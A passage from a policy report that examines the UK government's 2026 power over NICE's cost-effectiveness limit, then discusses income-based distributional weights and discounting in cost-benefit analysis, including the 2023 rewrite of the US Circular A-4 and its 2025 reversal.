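The government decided that none of this should materially change its plans. It replied that the limit is "a matter of public policy" for elected ministers, and that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number it could not change. NICE may still consult on how to carry out a direction, and had already done so in January.

A minister signed UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 2 March, and they came into force on 24 March. On 2 April NICE announced that its committees would use the new limit immediately, including for appraisals already under way. NICE does not routinely reopen old refusals, so a drug it rejected in 2025 at £32,000 per QALY stays rejected unless the company has a good reason to ask for a new appraisal, such as important new evidence. The limits for ultra-rare diseases did not change,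 although the new power covers them.

### Democratic control

DHSC argues that the limit determines how much public money goes to new medicines and affects trade and investment as well as health. NICE's duties do not allow it to weigh trade and investment, so a minister who answers to voters should choose the number. NICE agrees that an elected government should decide how much to spend. The history of the limit supports DHSC's argument, because the old range came from the habits of appointed committees, no voter or legislator had approved it, and for two decades nobody took responsibility for leaving it unchanged.

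Critics fear political interference. The family doctors' professional body, the RCGP, warned in *Changes to NICE regulations* that removing consultation would further undermine NICE's independence and credibility and leave patients with less influence. The regulations partly address this concern, since ministers still cannot tell NICE which medicines to recommend. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), the health minister Baroness Merron also promised a "high bar" for future changes. That is a statement of intent, and a later minister could raise or lower the limit without breaking the regulations.

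The way ministers used their authority makes a weaker case for democratic control. They announced the new limit before they had the power to set it and before anyone could comment. The published impact assessment gives no costs or benefits, because DHSC reasoned that the power itself costs nothing and only a direction made under it would. In June 2026 Benger told the Lords committee he understood that the government had completed an assessment of the rise, but that he had not seen it and did not believe it was public. Lord Drayson asked how anyone could negotiate such a change without being able to measure its impact.

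Parliament did not vote on the regulations either. They followed the negative procedure, under which an instrument becomes law when a minister signs it and stands unless either House annuls it, usually within 40 days. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *55th Report* (2026) drew the regulations to the House of Lords' attention on the ground that ministers had not explained their aim and intended use clearly enough. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the legal quality of regulations but not the wisdom of the policy, found that ministers had made an unexpected use of the power they relied on. It reported only four of the 1,324 instruments it examined that session for unusual or unexpected use, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. In April, 38 MPs signed a motion to annul the regulations, but the time for objections ran out on 27 April and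 the motion lapsed when the session ended two days later. A new motion to revoke them had 18 signatures.

### Lost health

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they cover different things. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that the government has budgeted for spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion between 2025–26 and 2028–29. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, thought the figure would be nearer £1 billion. Claxton estimated that the higher limit alone would eventually cost the NHS about £5 billion, because it applies to more drugs each year. He estimated that the cut in company repayments would add much more.

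£1 billion produces about 67,000 QALYs when spent on existing NHS services at £15,000 per QALY, but about 29,000 when spent on new drugs at £35,000 per QALY. Moving the money to new drugs could lose more QALYs than this, since some of it would go on higher prices for drugs the NHS would have bought anyway.

Streeting promised not to cut services to pay for the deal, and DHSC's budget is growing. The health economist Ed Wilson answers that new money could also be spent on other things, and that shortening surgical waiting lists would probably produce more health than new drugs. He seems right about health. The government's better defence is that tariff-free exports and investment by drug companies are worth some lost health. That could be true, but the government has not published an estimate of the health lost or of the gains from exports and investment.

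The patients who gain are easier to find. NICE already recommended 91 percent of medicines, and it expects to approve three to five more a year. Benger's example was givinostat for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which NICE approved near the top of the new range and would very probably have refused under the old one. The trade association estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, 2026). In July the government credited the change with nine extra approvals in about three months, nearly twice the most NICE expected in a year (UK government, *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots*, 2026). Some companies had paused their appraisals to wait for the higher limit, which may have bunched approvals together. Benger also told the peers that nobody can observe what price a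 company would have accepted if the limit had stayed at £30,000.

The July announcement also bears on the charge of interference. In March the government declined to take a power over NICE's other methods, and called NICE's freedom to set them "vitally important". In July a taskforce of government, industry and NHS representatives announced a pilot that would count the productivity benefits of medicines, such as helping patients return to work. Companies had asked for something similar in the consultation. This is only a pilot, but a method that credits a return to work would favour treatments for people of working age over treatments for pensioners, even when both provide the same health benefit.

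## Adding gains and losses across people: the weights inside the sum

NICE's pilot would favour patients of working age through what it counts. Officials can also favour one group through how they add gains and losses, even if they have measured each one correctly. American agencies count a dollar the same for everyone, although an extra dollar matters more to some people than to others.

### A policy that passes

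Suppose an airport wants to run flights later into the night. Ten thousand households with incomes of $160,000 would use the flights, and each would pay $1,200 a year to have them. Another 10,000 households, with incomes of $40,000, live under the flight path, and each would need $1,000 a year to compensate for the noise. The richer group gains $12 million a year and the poorer group loses $10 million.

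The plan passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the flyers could pay the residents $11 million, which would leave each group $1 million better off. If they pay nothing, each household under the flight path loses the equivalent of 2.5 percent of its income, and the analyst still records a net gain of $2 million.

Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Feldman recounts in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that Kaldor thought an economist had made the case for repeal once he showed that everyone else could compensate the landowners and still be better off. Kaldor considered whether they should do so a political question.

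Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened that task to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Combining the readings requires weights, and he saw no reason to prefer one set. Equal weights, he wrote, are "just one possible system of weights like the rest". The compensation test seemed to avoid this problem because an economist only has to check whether the winners could pay the losers, but they would pay in money, and people with more money can offer more for the same benefit. An AI developer who adds up people's scores also has to choose weights.

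### Deriving the weight

Economists usually assume that a person with income y gets this much welfare from it:

u(y) = y^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε), or ln(y) when ε = 1

The value of one more dollar to her is the slope of that curve, y^(−ε). The power ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At ε = 1, someone with twice the income gets half as much from it. Dividing the value of a dollar at her income by its value at a reference income, usually the median, gives her distributional weight:

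weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^ε

A reference income of $80,000 is twice the income of the airport's neighbours and half that of its customers. The table shows the example's results for several powers, measured in millions of dollars to someone with the reference income.

| ε | Weight, $40,000 | Weight, $160,000 | Gain to richer group | Loss to poorer group | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
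| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 10.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 11.2 | 10.7 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 20.0 | −14.0 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 4.9 | 24.6 | −19.7 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 40.0 | −37.0 |

The plan fails at any power above about 0.13. The economist Daniel Acland, who helped the FDA weight a proposed rule in 2024, puts the likely range at 1.2 to 2.0. The estimates come from data on how people insure themselves and how they divide money between spending and saving (Acland 2025, *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*). At his midpoint of 1.6, the plan would fail even if the winners earned only 13 percent more than the losers.

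An unweighted sum of dollar gains and losses gives more weight to the welfare of richer people if an extra dollar matters less to them. Each person's gain in dollars is their gain in welfare divided by the value of an extra dollar to them, so adding dollars multiplies each person's welfare by y^ε, where y is income and ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If ε is 1, the welfare of a household on $160,000 counts four times as much as that of one on $40,000, and if ε is 1.3 it counts about six times as much. An analyst who wants the unweighted total to measure welfare must believe either that an extra dollar matters equally to everyone or that rich people's welfare deserves more weight. She could instead present the total only as what the winners could afford to pay, but then it doesn't show that the policy makes people better off overall.

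The explicit weights also rest on the moral assumption that a rich person and a poor person would get the same benefit from an extra dollar if their incomes were equal. Insurance choices do not prove this, because they show only how much less an extra dollar would mean to one person if she became richer. Still, most people would find this easier to defend than assuming that ε is zero.

### Unpaid compensation and reversals

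Hicks wrote that reforms generally went through amid conflict and without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a way of compensating its losers, and to count any output lost in raising the money. In the airport example, the flyers could no longer fully compensate the residents if more than a sixth of each payment were lost to administration and reduced work. For this reason, Hicks expected that economists would have to reject many reforms with small gains. The later textbook test dropped this requirement.

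In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose Adam has two loaves of bread and Eve has one cheese. A policy would leave Adam with one loaf and Eve with two cheeses. Both prefer a loaf and a cheese to two of either.

- If the policy goes ahead, Eve gains a cheese. She could give Adam most of it, which he would like better than his lost loaf, and keep a slice for herself. The policy passes.
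- If the government then reverses it, Adam gains a loaf. He could give Eve most of it, which she would like better than her lost cheese, and keep a slice. The reversal passes as well.

Each situation looks worth leaving because the value of bread in terms of cheese depends on who has what. Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson set a stricter test in 1950, comparing every distribution possible after the change with every distribution possible before it. Few policies could meet it.

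In practice, analysts add up what each winner would pay for a change and subtract what each loser would have to be paid to accept it. *Wealth, Schmealth* (Hemel 2024) calls this sum the traditional cost-benefit test. In 1974 Robin Boadway found a case in which the total is positive both for moving existing goods between two people and for moving them back. Feldman reports later work showing that such cases are common when relative prices change.

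These reversals matter less for ordinary regulation than for large reforms. Feldman notes that they disappear when relative prices stay the same, and a limit on arsenic in water barely affects other prices, whereas a carbon tax or a trade agreement could change many at once. The unpaid compensation, however, is a problem for rules of any size.

### Leaving distribution to taxes

The standard defence of unweighted totals is that governments should use taxes and benefits to help the poor. Kaplow and Shavell (1993), in *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax*, argued that redistributing through legal rules is systematically less efficient than doing it through income tax. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and a safety rule costs people another 1 percent of their earnings and benefits poorer people. People keep 69 cents of each extra dollar they earn, as they would under a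 31 percent tax, so the rule and the higher tax discourage work equally. But if the rule also requires safety devices that cost more than they are worth, it wastes money that the tax would not. The government could drop the rule, raise the tax to 31 percent and share out the savings so that everyone was better off.

On this view, the city should approve the night flights, tax people on high incomes and pay people on low ones. Rejecting the plan would forgo $2 million. Weisbach (2024) adds that rules may redistribute in opposite directions. If one rule shifts $5 million to the poor at a cost of $1 million, and another shifts $4 million back at the same cost, the two rules together move $1 million to the poor at a cost of $2 million. He also doubts that the United States will develop institutions that can coordinate redistribution across its legal rules.

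Kaplow and Shavell's argument shows that a better combination of rule and tax exists, but not that anyone will adopt it. It also works best when a policy affects everyone on the same income in the same way. Aircraft noise, for example, depends on where people live, so a tax benefit for people earning $40,000 would pay the same amount to families who never hear a plane. Revesz (2018), in *Regulation and Distribution*, makes a similar point about pollution and unsafe workplaces, and argues that congressional gridlock makes compensation through taxes even less likely. Revesz, who later ran OIRA, proposed a standing interagency body to help groups that rules harm, including towns that lose a large share of their jobs.

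Zachary Liscow, a law professor and former chief economist at OMB, argues more generally in "Redistribution for Realists" (2022) that voters are often more willing to help poor people through services and other policies than through cash and higher taxes. If so, the transfers that Kaplow and Shavell rely on won't happen, and an agency that waits for them is choosing the unequal result. Gains and losses might still balance out over many policies, but only if the same people don't keep losing, and totals based on what people can pay tend to favour projects for the rich.

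Congress would also need to know whom to compensate. Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser, in *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analysis*, found that agencies provide little information on who bears the effects of their rules, and that what they do provide often covers health benefits but not costs. *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation* (2022) concludes that virtually no analyses would let a regulator tell whether a rule helps or harms a particular group on balance. These findings are the best evidence for the charge of distributional blindness because they also undermine the main defence, as a legislature cannot make up for losses that nobody has reported.

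Raskolnikov observes in *Distributional Arguments, in Reverse* that many scholars who would leave distribution to the tax system also oppose special help for people harmed by legal reforms. Someone who holds both views would offer a miner who loses his job because of a new rule only what the tax and benefit system gives anyone else with his new, lower income.

### Weights in British practice

HM Treasury has recommended income weights since at least 2003, according to Matthew Adler's overview, *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*. The 2022 edition of the Green Book suggested a power of 1.3, which the fourth row of the airport table uses. But it is hard to name a major British project that ministers approved or rejected because of an income weight. The Treasury lets analysts decide when weighting is worthwhile, and many lack data on the incomes of the people affected. Adler notes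 that the World Bank also used weights for a time and that American agencies rarely if ever did. OMB allowed them in 2023 and withdrew that permission in 2025.

British transport planners use a simpler correction. They value an hour saved on a leisure trip at a national average, whatever the traveller earns, so a road through a rich suburb does not look better just because its drivers would pay more to save time. Like the uniform VSL, this correction adjusts benefits but not costs.

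Health economists have developed a different kind of weighting, distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. The analyst estimates how many QALYs each social group gains from a treatment and how many it loses when the NHS spends less on other care, and can then give extra weight to QALYs for groups with worse lifetime health. Suppose programme A adds 1,000 QALYs, including 300 for the most deprived fifth of the population, and programme B adds 900, including 450 for that group. A is better if every QALY counts the same, but B is better if a QALY for the most deprived fifth counts more than 1.67 times as much as one for anyone else.

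NICE now accepts such analyses as evidence, but it has no fixed weight for deprivation like the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 it uses for severe disease. Its committees use their judgement to account for inequality, as they did for the sickle cell treatment. They now have better information, but the rule they apply has not changed.

### Whether agencies can do it

Economists who oppose weighting often say agencies lack the data. In 2023, 15 former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and former editors of its journal wrote to OIRA that "in most cases, agencies do not have the experience or tools to do this". Acland and Greenberg (2025) responded in *Practical issues in conducting distributional weighting in benefit‐cost analysis* by weighting several real policies and setting out simplified steps for others to follow.

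In his own later work, Acland uses surveys of individual households instead of broad income bands. He picks a sample that resembles the people a rule affects and adjusts their incomes for taxes, benefits and household size. He then uses a quantity proportional to each household's gain or loss, such as how much of a product it buys. He multiplies each household's quantity by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the unweighted sum to get one weight for the whole group. The analyst multiplies the agency's existing estimate by this group weight.

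Weighting made little difference to the analysis of a proposed rule protecting workers from heat, although Acland had expected it to favour the rule. Exposed workers are not especially poor, so the weight on benefits was 1.019, and the weight on costs was 0.938. Weighting raised the ratio of benefits to costs from 1.18 to about 1.3.

He reports a larger change for a rule raising the pay of teachers in Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor families. Unweighted, the rule gave teachers $1.18 billion in benefits and cost taxpayers $1.89 billion. He reports a weighted benefit of $980 million and a weighted cost of $960 million, so the rule just breaks even. But his published weight for teachers, 0.713, gives a benefit of only about $840 million, which would be less than the weighted cost. The teachers' weight is below 1 because many of them live with someone who earns much more.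 The weight for the children's households was above 4, but the agency had put no value on the children's benefits.

Acland's analysis of a rule on talc in cosmetics shows how much one assumption about shareholders can matter. Household shareholders had a weight of 0.447, since most are well off. But non-profit bodies such as universities own almost 40 percent of American shares, and Acland assumed that their work benefits everyone equally. They therefore had a weight of 2.044, because equal benefits for everyone include many dollars for people on low incomes. This brought the overall weight on companies' costs to 1.032. Someone who thinks university endowments mainly benefit better-off families would get a much lower overall weight, and so a lower weighted cost for the rule.

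Weighting doesn't always strengthen the case for regulation. Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* (2022) points out that analysts must weight costs as well as benefits, so a cost that rich and poor people share equally in dollars counts for more after weighting. A rise in water bills is roughly this kind of cost.

Very low incomes cause another problem. At a power of 1.6, someone with a twentieth of the reference income has a weight of about 121, so a few such people could decide the result. Acland limits weights to between 0.2 and 5. He admits these limits are arbitrary but argues that analysts mainly need to agree on them.

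His examples show that a skilled economist can use existing data to weight a rule's costs and benefits. But he advocates the method, and his examples do not show that two agencies working separately would reach similar weights. It is also unclear how the public would react. LPE Project's *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* suggests that openly giving some people's benefits more weight could offend American ideas of formal equality, but finds no direct evidence either way.

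### Rules whose purpose is redistribution

The advice to leave distribution to taxes fails when a rule is itself part of the tax or benefit system. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, points out that Congress often leaves agencies to decide details such as who qualifies for health care or housing assistance, and that OMB's standard guidance applies to those rules too. An analyst who follows it counts the transferred money as no net gain or loss, because one side's gain cancels the other's loss, and is left to weigh only the paperwork and other side effects.

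The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Executive actions to reform the cost-benefit analysis of U.S. tax regulations* gives an example. One regulation would raise $150 from rich taxpayers, who would spend $20 on accountants and lawyers to get around it. Another would raise $100 from poor taxpayers, who would spend $2. The conventional method counts costs of $20 and $2, so it favours taxing the poor. Using the airport example's weights with a power of 1, the rich taxpayers' $170 loss counts as $85 and the poor taxpayers' $102 loss counts as $204. If the revenue has a weight of 1, the tax on the rich produces a net gain of $65 and the tax on the poor a net loss of $104.

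In *Reforming regulation*, Leiserson (2026) proposes exempting such rules instead. He would restore an exemption for tax rules that was in place for most of the past four decades and that President Trump revoked in both terms. He would also exempt rules for Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, food assistance and the subsidised health insurance marketplaces, and let agencies identify others case by case. Agencies would still publish whatever analysis they thought useful, but OIRA would no longer approve the rules. According to Leiserson, transfer rules made up roughly half of the rules OIRA reviewed between 2002 and 2023.

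His main example is a set of measures the Treasury announced in 2024 against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which it expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one of them, its analysis found no material economic effect except a $163 million saving in compliance costs for businesses. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first covers all the measures and the second only one. But the analysis put no value on the tax the government would stop collecting.

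Leiserson is right that a total that leaves out transfers cannot show whether a transfer rule is worthwhile. But exempting such rules from cost-benefit analysis would remove a check on agencies, since each could choose the analysis that suited its rule. Requiring agencies to report who gains, who loses and what compliance costs would keep some of that check without requiring a single total.

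## Discount rates and income weights: Circular A-4 rewritten in 2023 and restored in 2025

Income weights like Acland's had official approval in the United States for less than 15 months. In November 2023 OMB rewrote Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies, and allowed them to weight gains and losses by income. It also lowered the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce the value of future gains and losses. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version.

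### How discounting works

To compare a future benefit with a cost today, an analyst converts the benefit to a present value:

present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. Suppose a rule would prevent $1 billion of flood damage, at today's prices, 50 years from now.

| Discount rate | Present value of $1 billion in 50 years |
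|---|---|
| 7% | $34 million |
| 3% | $228 million |
| 2% | $372 million |

An agency could justify spending 11 times as much on the rule at a 2 percent discount rate as at 7 percent. If the rule cost $300 million today, it would pass a cost-benefit test at 2 percent but not at 3. The rate matters much less over short periods. If the damage were 10 years away, the present value at 2 percent would be 1.6 times the value at 7 percent. The same arithmetic applies to health, and NICE usually discounts QALYs at 3.5 percent a year.

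### Facts and ethics in the rate

One argument for discounting is that money can be invested instead. At 7 percent a year, $34 million invested today grows to $1 billion in 50 years. Spending $300 million on flood defences would then leave future residents with far less than investing the same sum for them. Economists can measure returns on investment, so this part of the choice is factual. But the argument holds only if somebody sets the money aside and hands it over in 50 years. Governments rarely do this, so future residents are like the households under the flight path, whom the winners could compensate but don't.

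The other main argument is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Economists often write this as:

r = δ + εg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and ε is the exponent also used to set income weights. δ is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. If g is 1.5 percent and ε is 1.4, the discount rate is 2.1 percent when δ is zero and 3.1 percent when δ is 1 percent.

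Growth is a forecast, but δ is an ethical choice when the people affected are not yet born. A person's preference for enjoying her own money sooner does not show that someone else's suffering matters less because he will be born later. Groups on opposite sides of the 2023 dispute recognised the ethical element. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*, from a group that favours less regulation, describes the rate as "a normative policy choice made by the analyst". The Environmental Defense Fund's *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards* welcomes a lower rate because it stops officials from devaluing threats to future generations.

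The formula also creates a problem for unweighted analysis. An analyst who discounts future dollars because their recipients will be richer has little reason to count a dollar the same for rich and poor people alive today. She can avoid the inconsistency by defending the rate as a return on investment, but then she must assume that somebody will compensate future people.

### From 10 percent to 2 percent

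OMB first recommended a discount rate of 10 percent and cut it to 7 percent under President George H. W. Bush, according to Graham and Noe (2026) in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*. In 2003 it told agencies to report their results at both 3 and 7 percent because, Graham and Noe explain, economists could not agree on one rate. The 3 percent rate approximated what savers earned on government bonds. The 7 percent rate approximated the pre-tax return on private capital and was meant for rules that displace business investment. Graham ran OIRA at the time and Noe was his adviser, so they are defending their own work, as they acknowledge.

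The 2003 circular also told agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents, to report effects abroad separately, and to describe who gained and lost without weighting by income. OMB left these instructions unchanged for 20 years even though real interest rates had fallen, much as NICE did with its price limit.

President Biden's OMB published a draft revision on 6 April 2023 and took comments for 74 days. OMB (2023) counted 4,498 submissions, but only 185 were unique and substantive, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025). A group of 102 economists supported the changes, while Republican leaders in Congress warned of "economy-crushing regulations", as ArentFox Schiff's *Administrative Law Update* reports. A contractor also selected nine expert reviewers, who wrote separate reports. OMB issued the final version on 9 November 2023.

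| | 2003 circular | 2023 circular |
|---|---|---|
| Main discount rate | 3 and 7 percent | 2 percent |
| Effects in the far future | No set schedule of lower rates | Rate falls to 1.1 percent by 2164 |
| Rules that displace investment | Use 7 percent | Adjust the cost, then use 2 percent |
| Income weights | None | Optional, with ε at 1.4 |
| Effects abroad | Reported separately | Allowed in the main total in some cases |
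| Updates | No timetable | Discount rates every three years |

The discount rate falls over time because the right rate is uncertain. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A benefit of $1 billion due in 100 years is worth $370 million at the lower rate and $8 million at the higher one. The average is $189 million, the same value that a single rate of 1.7 percent gives. For a benefit due in ten years, the equivalent single rate is 2.8 percent. The lower rate has more influence over longer periods because the higher one reduces distant benefits to almost nothing. OMB set rates of 2.0 percent for effects up to 2079 and 1.1 percent for effects from 2164 to 2172, according to The National Law Review.

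OMB replaced the 7 percent rate with a method called the shadow price of capital. Suppose a rule makes companies cancel $100 million of investment, and each dollar would have produced future consumption worth $1.20 today. The analyst counts a cost of $120 million and discounts everything else at 2 percent. Under the old method, because the costs fell on investment, she would also have discounted the benefits at 7 percent, which would have reduced benefits to people 50 years from now to almost nothing. Graham and Noe accept that 7 percent is too high for benefits that stretch over many decades.

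### The reviewers and the discount rate

The draft had proposed a discount rate of 1.7 percent, the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government bonds over three decades. Several reviewers thought that a figure like 1.7 suggested more precision than anyone had. Christina Romer, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, pointed out that expansionary monetary policy had held down bond returns for much of the previous 15 years. The economist Glenn Blomquist noted that many people face interest rates much higher than 1.7 percent. William Pizer of Duke University wanted to add about 1 percentage point for risk.

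OMB moved to a 2 percent discount rate. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist 2025) accuses OMB of ignoring a near consensus around 3 percent, but the reviews it quotes are more divided. Joseph Cordes, Scott Farrow and Pizer recommended 3 percent as the main rate, and Blomquist wanted at least 3.4 percent. Kenneth Gillingham and Kip Viscusi suggested 2 percent, and Romer preferred a range of 2 to 3 percent. Joseph Aldy and the law professor Cary Coglianese wanted several rates and did not insist on one main figure.

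Blomquist has a stronger case for using several rates, which most of the reviewers requested. Graham and Noe agree and report that the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis also opposed a single rate. In favor of one rate, Frikk Nesje and colleagues argued in 2024 that several sets of totals can confuse officials. An official who receives a positive total at 3 percent and a negative one at 7 percent can also pick whichever she prefers. To avoid this problem, Romer suggested publishing the costs and benefits for each year so that anyone could apply a different rate.

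### Optional weights

OMB let agencies use income weights in their main result, as long as they also reported the conventional one. With ε at 1.4, a dollar counts as $2.60 for a household on half the median income and as $0.38 for one on twice the median. The airport plan, which had a net benefit of $2 million without weights, would have a net loss of about $22 million with them.

Equitable Growth (2023) argued that income weights would help officials see losses that cancel out in conventional totals. In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed restricting eligibility for food assistance, and its analysis counted billions of dollars in cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the government. Under OMB's weights, moving a dollar from a household with half the median income to one with the median income would count as a net loss of $1.64.

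By Blomquist's reading, all the reviewers except Romer wanted the conventional total to remain the main one, and Romer did not address the point directly. Pizer was concerned that weights would tend to overwhelm everything else in the calculation. At OMB's value of ε, a rule could cost households with twice the median income almost $7 for each dollar it gave to households with half the median and still pass the weighted test. Someone who believes an extra dollar matters seven times as much to the poorer household should accept that result, unless Congress would help such households more cheaply through taxes.

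Aldy and Viscusi objected that agencies would count income twice. In the earlier VSL example, a household on $40,000 would pay $76 to remove a small risk of death, but EPA counts a uniform $100. If the median income is $80,000, this household's weight is about 2.6, which raises its own $76 to $200 and EPA's $100 to $264. For the household on $160,000, weighting lowers its own $132 to $50 and EPA's $100 to $38. Robinson rejects the claim that a uniform VSL is itself a form of weighting, because agencies do not derive it from the value of an extra dollar. Her point is about terminology and does not remove the arithmetic problem. To apply income weights consistently, an analyst has to start from what each group would pay.

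The objection most relevant to any optional weight is that agencies could use it to manipulate results. Blomquist feared that agencies would push their analysts to become team players who adjust the numbers to support a policy, and so lose the objectivity that had kept cost-benefit analysis in use under many administrations. Coglianese supported weights as an occasional supplement but thought the draft "unduly permissive". An agency could choose to put the weighted total first only when that total suited it.

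Analysts would also have had discretion in calculating the weighted total. Robinson writes that economists know little about who bears the costs of a rule, since companies can raise prices, lower wages or accept smaller profits. If a rule cost companies $100 million and they passed the cost on to customers with half the median income, the weighted cost would be $264 million. If shareholders with twice the median income bore it instead, the weighted cost would be $38 million. A rule with $100 million in weighted benefits would fail under the first assumption and pass under the second, and an analyst might have no good evidence for either.

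But equal weights are also a choice, and Graham and Noe, like Hicks, find no definitive scientific case for any one set of weights. Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, traced much of the dispute to an old choice between measuring economic efficiency and measuring social welfare more broadly. Agencies also had to publish the conventional total, so readers could see how much the weights changed the result. Readers could not check the assumptions about who paid, however, unless the agency published costs and benefits for each income group, as Romer recommended. Cordes wanted agencies to stop there and leave the weights to elected officials, as analysts do with tax policy.

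### Counting effects abroad

Climate rules made the geographic scope of an analysis important. Suppose a rule costs Americans $50 million and prevents $100 million of climate damage, of which $10 million would fall on Americans. The rule passes a cost-benefit test if analysts count the benefits to everyone, but fails if they count only the benefits to Americans.

OMB treated global totals as an exception. It allowed them in the main analysis when effects on foreigners were a useful stand-in for effects on Americans or on national interests, when counting those effects could encourage other countries to act, or when legal obligations supported a global calculation. Agencies usually had to add a separate domestic estimate, unless they could not produce a reasonably accurate one or it was likely to mislead.

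Supporters of counting harm abroad argued that other countries reciprocate, which benefits Americans. Business groups answered that other countries have an incentive to benefit from American emissions cuts without making their own. OMB replied that agencies should judge the likelihood of either response case by case. Viscusi objected on principle that American policy should reflect the preferences of American citizens, so the main total should cover benefits to the United States. Gillingham thought a simple domestic figure could mislead because it would miss indirect effects on Americans. Graham and Noe found it implausible that agencies could estimate the worldwide damage from carbon emissions but not even a rough American share.

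Pizer would allow a global main total in some cases, but he wanted analysts to value effects abroad at what the people there would pay. Although this follows the logic of willingness to pay, it would value deaths in poor countries less than deaths in rich ones, the practice that provoked protests against the climate panel's economists in 1995.

OMB's published response opened with praise for the draft, including Viscusi's remark that it was "very well done". Viscusi had asked OMB to raise the discount rate, report domestic benefits whenever it reported global ones, and drop the income weights. OMB raised the rate to the 2 percent he had suggested, but kept the optional weights and still allowed agencies to omit a domestic estimate in some cases.

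### The reversal

On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the head of OMB to revoke the new circular "and all accompanying appendices" and reinstate the 2003 version. The instruction is in section 6(b) of Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). The rest of the order is mostly about limiting the cost of new rules, and does not mention discounting, income weights or effects abroad.

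The reversal did not follow the reviewers' criticisms, since the president also withdrew parts they had largely approved, such as the new advice on unquantified effects. The seven months of consultation and review gave the revision no legal protection, because a president can replace OMB's instructions without seeking comments.

A related document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes. OMB revised it along similar lines in November 2023, and Trump's order did not mention it. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), issued by OMB's director on 8 April 2025, revoked the revision and restored the 1992 version. For more than two months after the order, the government still had its 2023 methods for spending programmes, while its methods for regulations were due to return to those of 2003.

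### How much the 2023 circular changed

Few final rules can have been required to follow the revised circular. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), it applied from 1 March 2024 to proposed rules and to final rules that skip the usual proposal stage, and from 1 January 2025 to other final rules. Trump's order came 30 days after the second date. An agency that proposed a rule in late 2024 and finished it a year later would have had to change methods between the two stages.

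Nobody appears to have published a count of the rules that agencies analysed under the 2023 text. OMB's *FY23 Benefit Cost Report* (2025) covers 82 rules, but agencies issued all of them before the revision. Graham and Noe call for a comprehensive study of how much agencies improved their analysis of distribution under Biden.

No one appears to have published results for the same rule under both versions either. The table uses the arsenic rule to give a rough idea of the difference. It applies each discount rate to EPA's value of $6.1 million per death avoided, assuming that the deaths avoided come 20 years later. EPA's own figures at 7 percent were slightly higher.

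| Circular | Discount rate | Value per death avoided | Value of 21–30 deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | $1.6 million | $33–47 million |
| 2003 | 3% | $3.4 million | $71–101 million |
| 2023 | 2% | $4.1 million | $86–123 million |

The rule cost about $180 million a year, and preventing non-fatal cancers added at most $16 million in benefits. With a 20-year delay, the priced benefits would fall short of the costs under either circular. Income weights would not change this if every household paid the same increase in its water bill and got the same cut in risk, because they would multiply costs and benefits by the same factor. The choice of circular matters more for climate rules, whose benefits stretch over centuries and go largely to other countries.

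Agency practice also limits the effect of any revision. Robinson observes that agencies often ignore OMB's existing requirements, and that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits. Graham and Noe cite a study by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner in which only two of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 had fully quantified costs and benefits.

OMB does not appear to have proposed another version of Circular A-4 since. In autumn 2025 it set deadlines of 14 or 28 days for reviewing actions that cut regulation (The National Law Review, *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, 2025). In March 2026 it updated some rates under Circular A-94, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026).

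Graham and Noe, who served a Republican president, expect parts of Biden's revision to return. They predict that OMB will again require more than one discount rate, though perhaps not 3 and 7 percent, and that falling rates will become more common. They suggest a separate cost-benefit calculation for people on low incomes, alongside the ordinary total, instead of income weights. For the airport, officials would see the poorer households' $10 million loss next to the overall $2 million gain, and would have to decide for themselves how much that loss should count.

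## Whose preferences are counted: people as consumers and people as citizens

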